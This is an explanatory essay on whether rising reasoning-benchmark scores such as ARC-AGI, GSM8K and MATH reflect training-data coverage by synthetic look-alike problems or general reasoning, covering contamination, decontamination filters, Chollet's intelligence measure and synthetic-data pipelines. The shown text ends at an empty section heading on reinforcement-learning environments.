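# Do higher scores on reasoning benchmarks reflect synthetic-data coverage or general reasoning?

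## Benchmarks, training stages and the ways test content reaches training data

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI models can work out answers rather than recall them. Scores on such benchmarks have risen steeply, and one of the steepest rises was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. That May, the best systems solved 3.0% of the hidden puzzles that the foundation uses to test commercial models (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6%, the foundation reported. The foundation also runs a yearly contest on a separate hidden set, where the top score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

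The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third benchmark in the series, gives a reason to be careful with such numbers. It describes how developers can ask a model to generate more puzzles of the same kind, have it solve them, check the solutions, train on the reasoning that produced them, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the training data may cover the range of possible test puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out on a hidden one. The Foundation believes this has happened with leading commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". It published that statement in April 2026, so it does not cover the contest winners of the following December. In the Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that they think the effect helps models solve the puzzles but that they cannot quantify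 it.

So a steep rise in scores could come from better reasoning, more training on similar problems, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Distinguishing them requires knowing how benchmarks work, how developers train models, and how a training example can resemble a test item.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and held-out tests

A benchmark consists of problems, an answer key and a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of final answers that match the key. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers announcing a new model typically quote its accuracy on several benchmarks they describe as tests of reasoning. The paper's examples include GSM8K (school math word problems), AIME (a mathematics competition for high-school students) and ARC-AGI.

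A leaderboard is a public table or chart of scores. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page plots each system's score against its cost per task, because a system can often score higher by using more computation, which costs more. ARC Prize has pointed out that scores reported by developers are hard to compare, since the choice of problems and the wording of prompts vary. It therefore runs the tests itself for its verified leaderboard. Under its testing policy, a run can cost at most $10,000, and models solving the grid puzzles cannot search the web or execute code. A second, community leaderboard lists results that ARC Prize mostly does not check.

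A benchmark is a sample of all the puzzles of its kind that somebody might pose. A score of 60% on a test set of 120 puzzles is useful only if it predicts a score of roughly 60% on another 120. That inference fails if the model was trained on the test items. A model that has memorized the 120 answers can score 100% and still fail on a new puzzle, like a student who saw the exam paper a week early. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that the model has learned details of particular examples instead of a pattern that carries over to new ones. The standard remedy is for developers to hold out the test set, keeping its items out of everything the model learns from.

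### An ARC-AGI task

ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 share one format. Each task shows a few pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a very small task from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, in which each digit stands for a color:

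```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input     1 0          0 0          0 0          0 0
          0 0          4 0          6 0          0 8

Output    1 1          4 4          6 6           ?
          1 1          4 4          6 6
```

The answer is a two-by-two grid of 8s. One cell in each input has a color other than 0, and the rule spreads that color over the whole grid.

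Real tasks are larger and less obvious. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colors, and the solver gets two attempts at each test input. An answer counts only if the grid size and every cell's color are correct. In one ARC-AGI-2 task that Chollet and colleagues describe, the solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, rescale the colored objects, and place each in the hole that matches its shape. Participants in the Foundation's tests took 2.7 minutes on average per ARC-AGI-2 task, and the evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two participants solved.

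The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry that children have by about age four. Chollet's design also gives every task its own underlying logic, so that nobody should be able to prepare for a particular task in advance. It is disputed whether that still holds for a model that has practiced on millions of similar puzzles.

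### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-2 has four groups of tasks. Anyone can download the 1,000 public training tasks and use them to train a model. The 120 public evaluation tasks are also open to everyone, but ARC Prize asks developers not to train on them and warns against repeatedly adjusting a system based on its scores on them.

Another 120 tasks form the semi-private set. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests, because those models run only on the companies' computers. It requires each company to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time, which is why the set is called "semi-private". The contest uses the last 120 tasks, the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access.

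Scores can leak information about private test tasks even when nobody sees the tasks. The organizers of four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 scored entries on the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores over those years. A team that changed its program and saw its score rise learned a little about the hidden tasks.

A hidden test set keeps its own items out of the training data, but it doesn't keep out other puzzles of the same kind. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation matched its public and hidden evaluation sets so closely that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. This is good measurement practice because a result on one set then predicts the result on another. Its reviewers also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could solve and removed the overlap. But all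 the sets share a format and a stock of elementary ideas, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, dense practice can substitute for adaptation when public and private tasks are very similar. The Foundation therefore made the private environments in the third benchmark deliberately different from the public ones.

### Three stages of training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers usually train a model in stages, and test content can enter the training data at any stage.

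Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, such as web pages, books and computer code. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, and picks up grammar, facts and many patterns of argument as it does. If someone has posted a benchmark question with its answer on a forum, the pretraining text may well include a copy. The corpus is too large for people to read, so developers rely on automatic filters to find such copies.

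The next stage is fine-tuning on worked solutions. The developer trains the model on a much smaller set of questions, each with a full answer to imitate. People can write these solutions, but so can another model, which makes it easy to produce many of them for any type of problem the developer cares about.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model gets problems without worked solutions. It writes several attempts at each, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check an answer quickly, as with arithmetic, code that can be run against tests, and ARC-AGI grids. Since nobody needs to write solutions, the main limit is the supply of problems with checkable answers.

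Test content turned up at every training stage of Olmo 3, an open-corpus model (its developers publish the training data as well as the weights). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all the data from its later stages. Every dataset they searched contained problems equivalent to items in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. The reinforcement learning data also contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team had included these by mistake and has since fixed the error, but it suggests that developers can miss test items even when they publish their training data and filter it for overlap.

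A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before answering. Developers typically use reinforcement learning to train models to do this. The length of the reasoning varies widely. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

The written steps matter because a network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. With intermediate text, it can record a partial result and continue from there, for as many steps as the problem needs. Nwadike and colleagues build on this to define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. They argue that accuracy alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because recall can produce the same correct answer without such a search.

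### Five relations between training data and a test

Suppose a school arithmetic benchmark contains this item: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 31. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 48 minus 31, or 17. The table shows five ways training data can relate to that item, from closest to most distant. The verdicts in the last column are rough conventions, and not all developers apply them the same way.

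| Relation | Example in the training data | What the model still has to do at the test | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leakage | The item itself, word for word, perhaps with its answer | Recall "17" | Cheating if deliberate, a serious error if not |
| Semantic duplicate | "Six crates hold eight melons apiece. Once 31 melons have gone to market, what number stays behind?" | Recognize the same calculation under a different story | Cheating if someone reworded the test on purpose; otherwise it mostly goes unnoticed |
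| Benchmark-adjacent data | A problem that a model generated in the style of the benchmark: "A baker fills 9 trays with 12 rolls each, burns a quarter of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does she fill?" | Choose the right steps in a very familiar kind of problem | Disputed |
| Practice on the same type of task | A school workbook: "Rolls cost 40 cents each and a loaf costs $2.50. What do five rolls and a loaf cost?" | Turn an unfamiliar story into steps | Ordinary teaching |
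| Broad knowledge of the domain | A page that explains multiplication as counting equal groups | Find a method and carry it out | Ordinary teaching |

Developers agree most readily about exact leakage. They try to remove it by decontamination, which means filtering out training data that matches the test. The filters generally compare strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared runs of 50 characters. Either filter would catch a copy of the baker problem inside a longer document, but would miss the melon problem because it shares almost no wording with the baker problem.

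Spiesberger and colleagues found such a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. The training data contained a function that does the same job by a different method and with different variable names. When the researchers ran published filters over the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. These duplicates can occur without cheating, because flattening a list is a common programming exercise and a large enough collection of code will include it many times.

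Their definition of "duplicate" is also broad. It covers any training item that, once learned, is enough to solve the test item, including a more general problem that contains the test item as a special case. By that standard, a worksheet on "so many groups of so many, take some away" could count as a duplicate of the baker problem even if its numbers are different. In simple arithmetic, there is therefore no sharp line between the second row of the table and the rows below it. The line is probably easier to draw for a hard competition problem that depends on one unusual idea, because far fewer training items will contain that idea.

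Hardly anyone objects to teaching a model multiplication or training it on ordinary schoolbooks, but the number of similar problems it sees can matter. Nwadike and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through its fourth problem, while the second may complete problem 10,001 from a familiar pattern. No test item has leaked in either case. They use the term "task contamination" for the presence of a benchmark's training examples in pretraining data, and they consider the leak of test items more severe.

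Benchmark-adjacent data cause most of the disagreement, and the ARC Prize Foundation has treated them in two different ways. Its 2025 contest let teams train on puzzles they had generated themselves, and the winning team, NVARC, made heavy use of them. For the official leaderboard of the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* classes training on large numbers of synthetic look-alikes as "domain-specific overfitting", and the Foundation tries to discount any gains from it. The contest exists to draw out new open-source methods, while the leaderboard is supposed to show how a general-purpose model copes with a kind of problem that nobody prepared it for, like a person who arrives at the testing center without having heard of the game.

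## What separates general reasoning from coverage by training data

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 for an unprepared test-taker. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his 2019 paper introducing the benchmark, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. On this view, an intelligent system needs little prior knowledge and little practice before it can do something new. ARC Prize explains that the paper does not measure skill alone because a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill a test requires. Similarly, if two people play a card game equally well, but one learned the rules yesterday and the other has played since childhood, an observer can't tell from their play which of them learns faster.

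### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In simplified form, the definition is a ratio averaged over a range of tasks:

```
                                    difficulty of generalization
intelligence = average over tasks:  ----------------------------

priors + experience
```

The full formula also gives some tasks more weight than others, and it averages over the different courses of training that can bring a system to the required level of skill. Chollet expresses the three quantities in the ratio as amounts of information, which he measures using the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task.

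- **Priors** are what the system already knows about the task before it starts to learn. In a person they include whatever evolution supplied, such as the expectation that objects persist when out of sight. In a program they include anything the programmer built in.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. Information it has already absorbed adds nothing. Information it fails to absorb counts again each time it comes up, so a slow learner runs up a larger total than a fast one on the way to the same skill.
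- **Difficulty of generalization** is the distance between the training and the test. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and ask how much one would have to add to it to solve the test. If it already solves the test, the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 1.4. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 for the second. The first therefore counts as five times as intelligent on this task, although a test of skill would show no difference.

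Dense training on similar problems lowers the ratio by adding experience to the denominator and reducing the generalization difficulty in the numerator, because a program that handles a million similar puzzles probably handles the hidden test puzzles as well. The score can approach 100% while the measured intelligence approaches zero. Whether a language model's pretraining counts as priors or as experience makes little difference, since both are in the denominator.

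Nobody can calculate this ratio for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has trained on. In practice, researchers have used the definition to guide how they design tests, which is why ARC-AGI tasks rely only on core knowledge and give few examples.

Some readers also doubt that the definition captures everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper with almost the same title, makes this objection but still counts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. The dispute about benchmarks requires only that weaker claim.

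Nwadike and colleagues propose defining reasoning by how a model arrives at its answer. By this definition, a model can be reasoning even when its training has covered that kind of problem. For example, a model that has practiced on a million sudokus may still search through many steps to solve the next one. They also distinguish memorization, which fails when the wording changes much, from what they call comprehension, the completion of familiar patterns, which survives paraphrase. A model that passes a reworded test has therefore shown that it did not merely memorize the text, but its success may still come from training coverage.

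### Two ways to score 79%

A simple formula shows how coverage and general reasoning can produce the same score. Let c be coverage, the share of the kinds of problem in a test for which training supplied close examples. Let a be the model's accuracy on those kinds and b its accuracy on the rest. If every kind has equally many items, then

```
score = c·a + (1 − c)·b
```

Here, b is the closest measure of general reasoning, although it does not account for how much experience the model needed. All figures in the table below are invented.

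| Model and test | c | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before extra training | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 43% |
| Model A, after extra training | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 79% |
| Model B, same test | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 79% |
| Model A, new test | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Model B, new test | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 78% |

Model A's developer generates practice problems until they cover 90% of the test. This raises the model's score by 36 points, to 79%, but doesn't make it any better at unfamiliar problems. Model B also scores 79%, with little coverage, because it solves more than three quarters of the problems its training didn't prepare it for. On a new test that neither model's training covers well, A's score falls to 31%, while B's hardly changes.

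Model B would still drop less than Model A if both had started with the same coverage. If Model B's developer had also covered 90% of the original test, the model would have scored 84% on it and dropped 6 points on the new test, compared with 48 points for Model A. The drops differ because the gap between a and b is 60 points for Model A and 7.5 for Model B. Look-alike data make little difference to the score of a model that reasons well.

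An outsider who sees only the 79% score has one equation with three unknowns: coverage, accuracy on covered problems (a), and accuracy on uncovered problems (b). Even if a were known to be 0.85, b could be anything from 0, with coverage of about 93%, to 0.79, with no coverage. A second test with much lower coverage narrows this range, provided it is about as hard as the original.

That condition is hard to meet, because covered problems may also be easier. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, they were more likely to find duplicates of the easier problems. A model could therefore do worse on uncovered problems partly because those problems are harder for everyone. A lower score on a new test is good evidence that a model depends on coverage only if other evidence, such as human results, shows that the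 new test is about as hard as the old one.

### The coverage argument in four premises

The claim that recent gains reflect coverage more than reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Developers can sample a benchmark's task space densely. That is, they can produce so many and such varied practice problems that most test items have close relatives among them.
2. Training on these problems raises scores on test items that the model has never seen.
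3. The gain does not carry over to related tests.
4. This is how the leading closed models made their gains.

*ARC-AGI-3* asserts that tasks in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks can be densely sampled, that this helps on hidden tasks, and that it has happened with leading models. The claimed benefit on hidden tasks matches what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks.

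In the formula, dense sampling raises c. Scores on unseen items then rise because a is higher than b, while b stays the same because there is no carry-over. Premises 1 to 3 therefore establish that a model like Model A could exist, but not that any commercial model is one. Premise 4 needs evidence about particular models, such as what their developers trained them on, in what quantity, and how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Even with that evidence, the answer will probably be that coverage and reasoning each explain part of the rise, since a developer can add look-alike problems and improve the model's reasoning in the same year.

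Testimony from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, makes premise 4 plausible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that, from what he hears, every company has teams that build new environments for reinforcement learning (tasks on which a model can practice and receive a grade). He thinks researchers inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations on which they want the next model to look good. He offered this as one possible explanation for why models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. The incentive he describes exists wherever a company advertises its benchmark scores, but his account is partly hearsay and gives little indication of how large the effect is.

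Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. If practice on synthetic puzzles also made a model better at other kinds of problem, b would rise along with c, and the synthetic data would have improved the model's general reasoning. "Related tests" can also be more or less similar to the training data. Training on one set of programming exercises might improve a model's performance on another set but not its ability to find a flaw in a contract.

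*ARC-AGI-3* credits the leading models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar kinds of problems, rather than treating them as mere memorizers. It argues that they can therefore adapt to tasks a certain distance from their training data, and that dense sampling helps by bringing the hidden tasks within that distance. On this account, more practice reduces the adaptation a hidden puzzle requires but does not eliminate it.

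### A student, a chess player and a new proof

The distinction is easy to apply to Models A and B because the example fixes their numbers in advance. Real cases are less tidy.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes all the techniques. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. He asked Patel which would do better in their later career, and agreed when Patel chose the second. Sutskever thinks the models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations.

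In Chollet's terms, the two students have similar skill and very different amounts of experience. The one with 10,000 hours may still reason well, either because the practice taught things that are useful elsewhere or because the student was gifted to begin with. We can't tell from the contest results. Likewise, evidence that a benchmark was heavily covered removes a reason to think b is high, but it isn't a reason to think b is low.

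Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people simply have "it". Patel then suggested that pretraining might itself amount to the 10,000 hours, because the text already contains so much practice material. If he is right, a model with little special training for a benchmark may still have had a great deal of practice for it, so a fair comparison of two models has to count all of their training.

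An experienced chess player spots a trapped piece or a weakly defended king at a glance, having seen the same pattern in thousands of games. Yet most games reach a position that the player has never seen before. Whether training has covered that position depends on how broadly one defines a kind of problem. Training has covered every position if the kind is "chess", but almost none past the opening if each exact arrangement of pieces is its own kind.

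Coverage therefore can't be measured until someone decides how finely to divide the problems. Chollet's difficulty of generalization avoids this choice in principle, because it measures how much a solver must add to what the training examples already teach. A strong chess player probably has to add little in an ordinary game. The player would have to add more in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorized openings useless, and still more in an unfamiliar board game. A player who does well in all three has shown something that chess results alone cannot show. Patel gave a machine example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, when he interviewed Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's MuZero was a general method for learning games, but its developers trained a separate player for each one. Sutton replied that they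 had never set out to build a single player for all of them. That is fair, but each player's skill was still confined to its own game.

A model that recombines known steps into a new proof can still be reasoning, since every mathematician builds proofs from steps that others have used. Suppose that 50 standard steps are available at each point and that a proof takes ten of them. There are then 50^10 possible sequences, or about 10^17, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. To find one that works, a model must either search well or have learned which steps tend to help in which situations. If its training included no proof with a similar plan, success is evidence that b is above zero, at least in that part of mathematics.

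Patel suggested to Sutton that language models generalize more widely than earlier systems, since they have gone from addition to Math Olympiad-style problems, which call on many different techniques. Sutton answered that nobody really knows what information the models have had before, so a correct answer is hard to interpret. He also argued that solving a problem with only one solution does not demonstrate good generalization. In his view, a learner generalizes well when there are several ways to fit the known examples and it picks one that also works on new ones. His point about prior exposure is a good reason for caution with any single proof. His argument about unique solutions seems less convincing for mathematics, where many theorems have several proofs and a unique answer can still be very hard to find. Patel replied that a programmer can design a software library in many ways, and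 that coding agents increasingly choose designs that developers find satisfying.

*ARC-AGI-3* accepts that systems built on reasoning models can discover new things, and cites a novel result in quantum physics that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025. But it argues that these models can automate a domain only if the underlying model knows enough about it and the answers can be reliably checked. A new proof meets both conditions, so it can show real ability on an unfamiliar problem without showing how the same model would do in a field with little text and no way to check the answers, or how much experience it would need to become good there.

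### People also learn from practice

One objection is that this holds machines to a standard people don't meet. Surgeons and violinists practice for years, and we don't say their skill is only coverage. Humans also inherit a lot before they start learning. Patel suggested to Sutskever that childhood or evolution might be the human counterpart of pretraining, and Sutskever saw some similarity with both.

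Chollet's formula divides skill at new tasks by the practice and built-in knowledge that produced it, for both people and machines. In 2025, Sutskever compared the models of that time unfavorably with a fifteen-year-old, who has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that a model gets in pretraining. He said the teenager knows much less but knows it more deeply, and avoids mistakes that the models still made.

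The amount of practice is a poor guide to which people reach the top of a field. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* reports on an analysis in *Science* of sports, chess and classical music, which found that the most promising children rarely became the best adults in their field. The findings count against the popular rule that 10,000 hours of deliberate practice make a master. That rule goes back to a 1993 study of top violin students, who had averaged that many hours by age 20. The analysis concerns excellence within one field, though, and not the ability to cope with a new one.

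*ARC-AGI-3* draws a sharper contrast with people, saying that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning. That is plausible for grid puzzles, which need no special knowledge, but too strong as a general claim. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't reason their way to a new synthesis either. The difference is one of degree, in that a person can usually get started in a new domain after much less exposure than a model does.

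### Coverage and reasoning can grow together

Coverage and reasoning both come in degrees, and the same training can raise both. Suppose a new training run lifts Model A's coverage, c, from 0.3 to 0.6 and also lifts b from 0.25 to 0.5. The score rises from 43% to 71%, a gain of 28 points. If c changes first, coverage accounts for 18 points of the gain and reasoning for 10. If b changes first, coverage accounts for 10.5 and reasoning for 17.5. The split depends on the order because better reasoning adds less to the score when fewer problems are unfamiliar, so even with every number known, there is no single correct percentage of the gain to attribute to coverage.

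This is a serious problem for claims that a benchmark gain was, for instance, two-thirds coverage. It is less of a problem for the distinction itself, because we can still test whether b rose by measuring it on problems that training did not cover. In this example, Model A's accuracy on those problems doubled, and a suitable new test would show it. Spiesberger and colleagues, who expect some readers to treat their work as a debunking of language models, similarly write that the gains they studied are confounded, and so partly shallow, but not illusory.

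### Developers might bring every useful task into training

The most practical objection is that this distinction, even if real, may not matter. If developers can cover every task that people want done, the models can do all of them, whether or not they could handle an unfamiliar one. Patel raised this with Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. Chollet has conceded part of it. He called fitting a curve to a very large dataset "tremendously useful" for automating a known task that matches the training data, in a remark from October 2024 that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his weblog.

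Chollet told Patel that nobody can train a model on everything in advance, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. Even millions of training tasks, he argued, amount to zero percent of that space. But nobody will ever pose most of these tasks, and training data could still cover a high share of the tasks people actually bring to a model. A company that processes invoices, for example, needs a model that handles invoices. Chollet's point about change is stronger than his point about infinity, though developers can partly address it by retraining. How well that works depends on whether new kinds of task appear faster than developers can collect examples of them.

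Sutton has a related reply that doesn't depend on the world changing. A new employee becomes useful by learning how a particular company works and what its clients like, rather than what people like on average. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to have put all of this into the training data beforehand. Some of it is also private or known only to a few colleagues, so the model has to learn it on the job.

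In discussing their paper's limitations, Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid. One of their two replies is that developers who follow this strategy should say openly that they have departed from the assumptions of empirical risk minimization. This standard theory of training and testing assumes that the two sets of examples come from the same source and stay strictly separate, which makes the test error a fair estimate of the error on further examples. When developers fill in the training data around the test, the estimate is too optimistic for any use that the data does not cover equally well. A buyer could reasonably accept Model A for the 90% of problems that its training data covers, but would need to know that the 79% does not apply to other work.

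Their other reply is that even perfect interpolation (filling in between known examples) may not be equivalent in practice to solving problems outside the range of those examples. They make this point briefly and tentatively. The difference would matter most when users can't tell whether a request falls within that range, because a model could then fail without warning on a task that looks ordinary to them.

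General reasoning also differs from coverage in how much data it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the worry that developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The paper agrees that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but argues that this probably would not stop progress because developers would first use AI to develop better algorithms. If those algorithms need fewer examples of each job, they will have higher skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's sense, and automation will have come more from better learning than from complete coverage.

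## How synthetic training data are made and how densely they can cover a benchmark

Training data are a long way from covering every task in the economy, but a benchmark is a much smaller target. The first premise of the coverage argument is that developers can produce enough varied practice problems that most test items closely resemble some of them. Nobody could write millions of problems by hand, so the premise depends on whether models and programs can generate them.

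### The generate, solve, verify and train loop

With some invented details, one round of the loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes might go like this:

1. The developer shows a model a few public puzzles and asks for a new one. The model picks a rule, such as "keep only the largest object and turn it red", and writes a short program that applies it. It also draws four input grids, and running the program on them gives the four outputs. Three pairs serve as examples and the fourth as the test.
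2. The model then gets the puzzle without the program and makes 16 attempts, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A checker compares each answer with the correct grid, cell by cell. Suppose three of them match.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning in those three attempts, discards the other 13, and starts again with the improved model.

The automatic check also removes many bad puzzles, because a puzzle with no discoverable rule rarely yields a correct answer to train on.

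*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes a similar process for tasks such as planning a trip. DeepSeek gave an AI agent a category of task, a search tool and a place to run code. The agent collected data from the internet and wrote a set of tools for querying it. It then proposed an easy task and wrote two Python functions, one to solve the task and one to check the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the functions until it passed. Then it made the task harder, updated both functions, and repeated the process.

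One resulting task asks for a three-day itinerary that never repeats a hotel or restaurant and whose meal budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but checking one is easy. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that generated them solved only 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%. A model can therefore write tasks much harder than those it can reliably solve, so the loop can do more than practice skills the model already has.

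DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A filter like this is unavoidable because training needs at least one success to learn from. As a result, the loop probably covers a benchmark's hardest problems last, after earlier rounds have made the model strong enough to solve some of them.

A generator that imitates the public puzzles will sometimes produce a hidden puzzle's rule by chance, even if no hidden puzzle has leaked, because the two sets share ideas.

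### Rephrasing and translating text

Most synthetic pretraining text starts from something a person wrote. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, gives an example of rephrasing that keeps the facts of a sentence about California's electricity but changes almost every word around them. In the original, the state generated about 285 TWh in 2019 and solar contributed nearly a fifth. In the rephrased version, the grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours, with solar supplying close to 20%.

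Developers rephrase existing text because they are running short of good web text, and repeating the same text many times stops helping. According to Tramel, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 found that ten different rephrasings, each used once, worked at least as well as one rephrasing used ten times. Small, cheap models are good enough for this because they only have to reformat the text.

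Rewriting can also turn ordinary text into test questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to convert Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which produced 370 million documents. In a short trial run, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, by 3 points. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for training a coding model. A larger model wrote several questions and answers about each web page, with the reasoning growing more complex from one question to the next.

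Suppose one of those pages contains the baker problem from the first section. A good rephrasing model will change the wording but keep the trays, the rolls and the answer. If the developer filters for benchmark items before rephrasing, the filter can catch the original. If the developer filters only afterwards, the filter may find no matching string and leave an unintended semantic duplicate in the corpus.

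Translation can have the same effect. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.83 trillion tokens. It then trained the larger model, Super, on a further 100 billion tokens, about a tenth of them Indian-language text, part synthetic and part natural. Scores rose by 5.0 to 9.8 points on all five Indian-language benchmarks, with the largest gain on a translation of GSM8K.

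A GSM8K problem on an English web page could have entered the training data this way, in a form that a filter for English strings would miss. But a simpler explanation for the gain is that Super got better at reading languages such as Hindi and Tamil, which should reduce its mistakes on math problems in those languages. It already solved 73% of the translated problems before this stage.

### Textbooks and exercises

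A developer can also ask a model to write lessons and exercises from scratch instead of rewriting existing text. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. According to Tramel, Phi-1 used about 7 billion tokens of synthetic text in 2023, and Phi-4 used about 400 billion in 2024, roughly 40% of its training data. He argues that the method is hard to scale much further because somebody has to list everything a model should know.

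Listing topics is easier when the goal is a particular benchmark. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of similar problems that developers are free to use, and a generator can take these as seeds. The Olmo team took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and generated 100 similar problems for each, or about 750,000 in total. The team also generated solutions in Python and conversations in English that discuss them. In a trial run that mixed this material equally with web text, the model gained 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K.

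So training data modeled on MATH helped just as much on a different math benchmark. By contrast, an older dataset, which its makers had judged by how much it improved GSM8K scores, added 38.2 points on GSM8K but only 10.4 on MATH in a similar trial. It contains GSM8K's own training split and a set of synthetic math called TinyGSM-MIND, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts at 17 million documents. Both trials measured gains against the model before the extra training, so some of each gain may come simply from training longer. Still, the older dataset's gain was almost four times as large on GSM8K as on MATH, which suggests that much of it was specific to GSM8K.

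*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used this method for many benchmarks at once to make "benchmark-oriented" data. A model wrote new questions based on the structure, difficulty and answer format of examples from the training splits of many public datasets. NVIDIA left out the test splits and said it aimed to help skills transfer between tasks. Adding the data raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Scores for general knowledge, code and common sense rose by about 2 points each, while math barely changed, from 87.6 to 87.9. The experiment doesn't show whether the GPQA gain came from familiarity with difficult multiple-choice questions or from better scientific reasoning.

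Leaving out the test split prevents deliberate copying, but training and test problems often have the same authors or come from the same exams. A new problem modeled on a training item can therefore be nearly identical to a test item that was never given to the generator.

### Solutions from a stronger model

Developers often get the worked solutions for fine-tuning from a stronger model, called the teacher. To teach Nemotron 3 Ultra to use the command line, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3.2 carry out tasks in a live terminal and collected about 370,000 conversations. The Olmo team wrote programs that generate problems, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reason through them, and kept the answers that a Python checker accepted.

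A teacher model that has memorized benchmark items can pass on those items as well as its method, because it may reproduce one when prompted for a challenging exercise. The student model's developers did not choose that item and may not recognize it.

Developers also reuse each other's synthetic datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training on a dataset that NVIDIA had released for fine-tuning. The general-knowledge part of that dataset contains "MMLU-style general QA" generated by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. EngGPT2's developers can search the dataset for copies of MMLU questions, but they have no practical way to find out what data DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were trained on.

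### Environments for reinforcement learning

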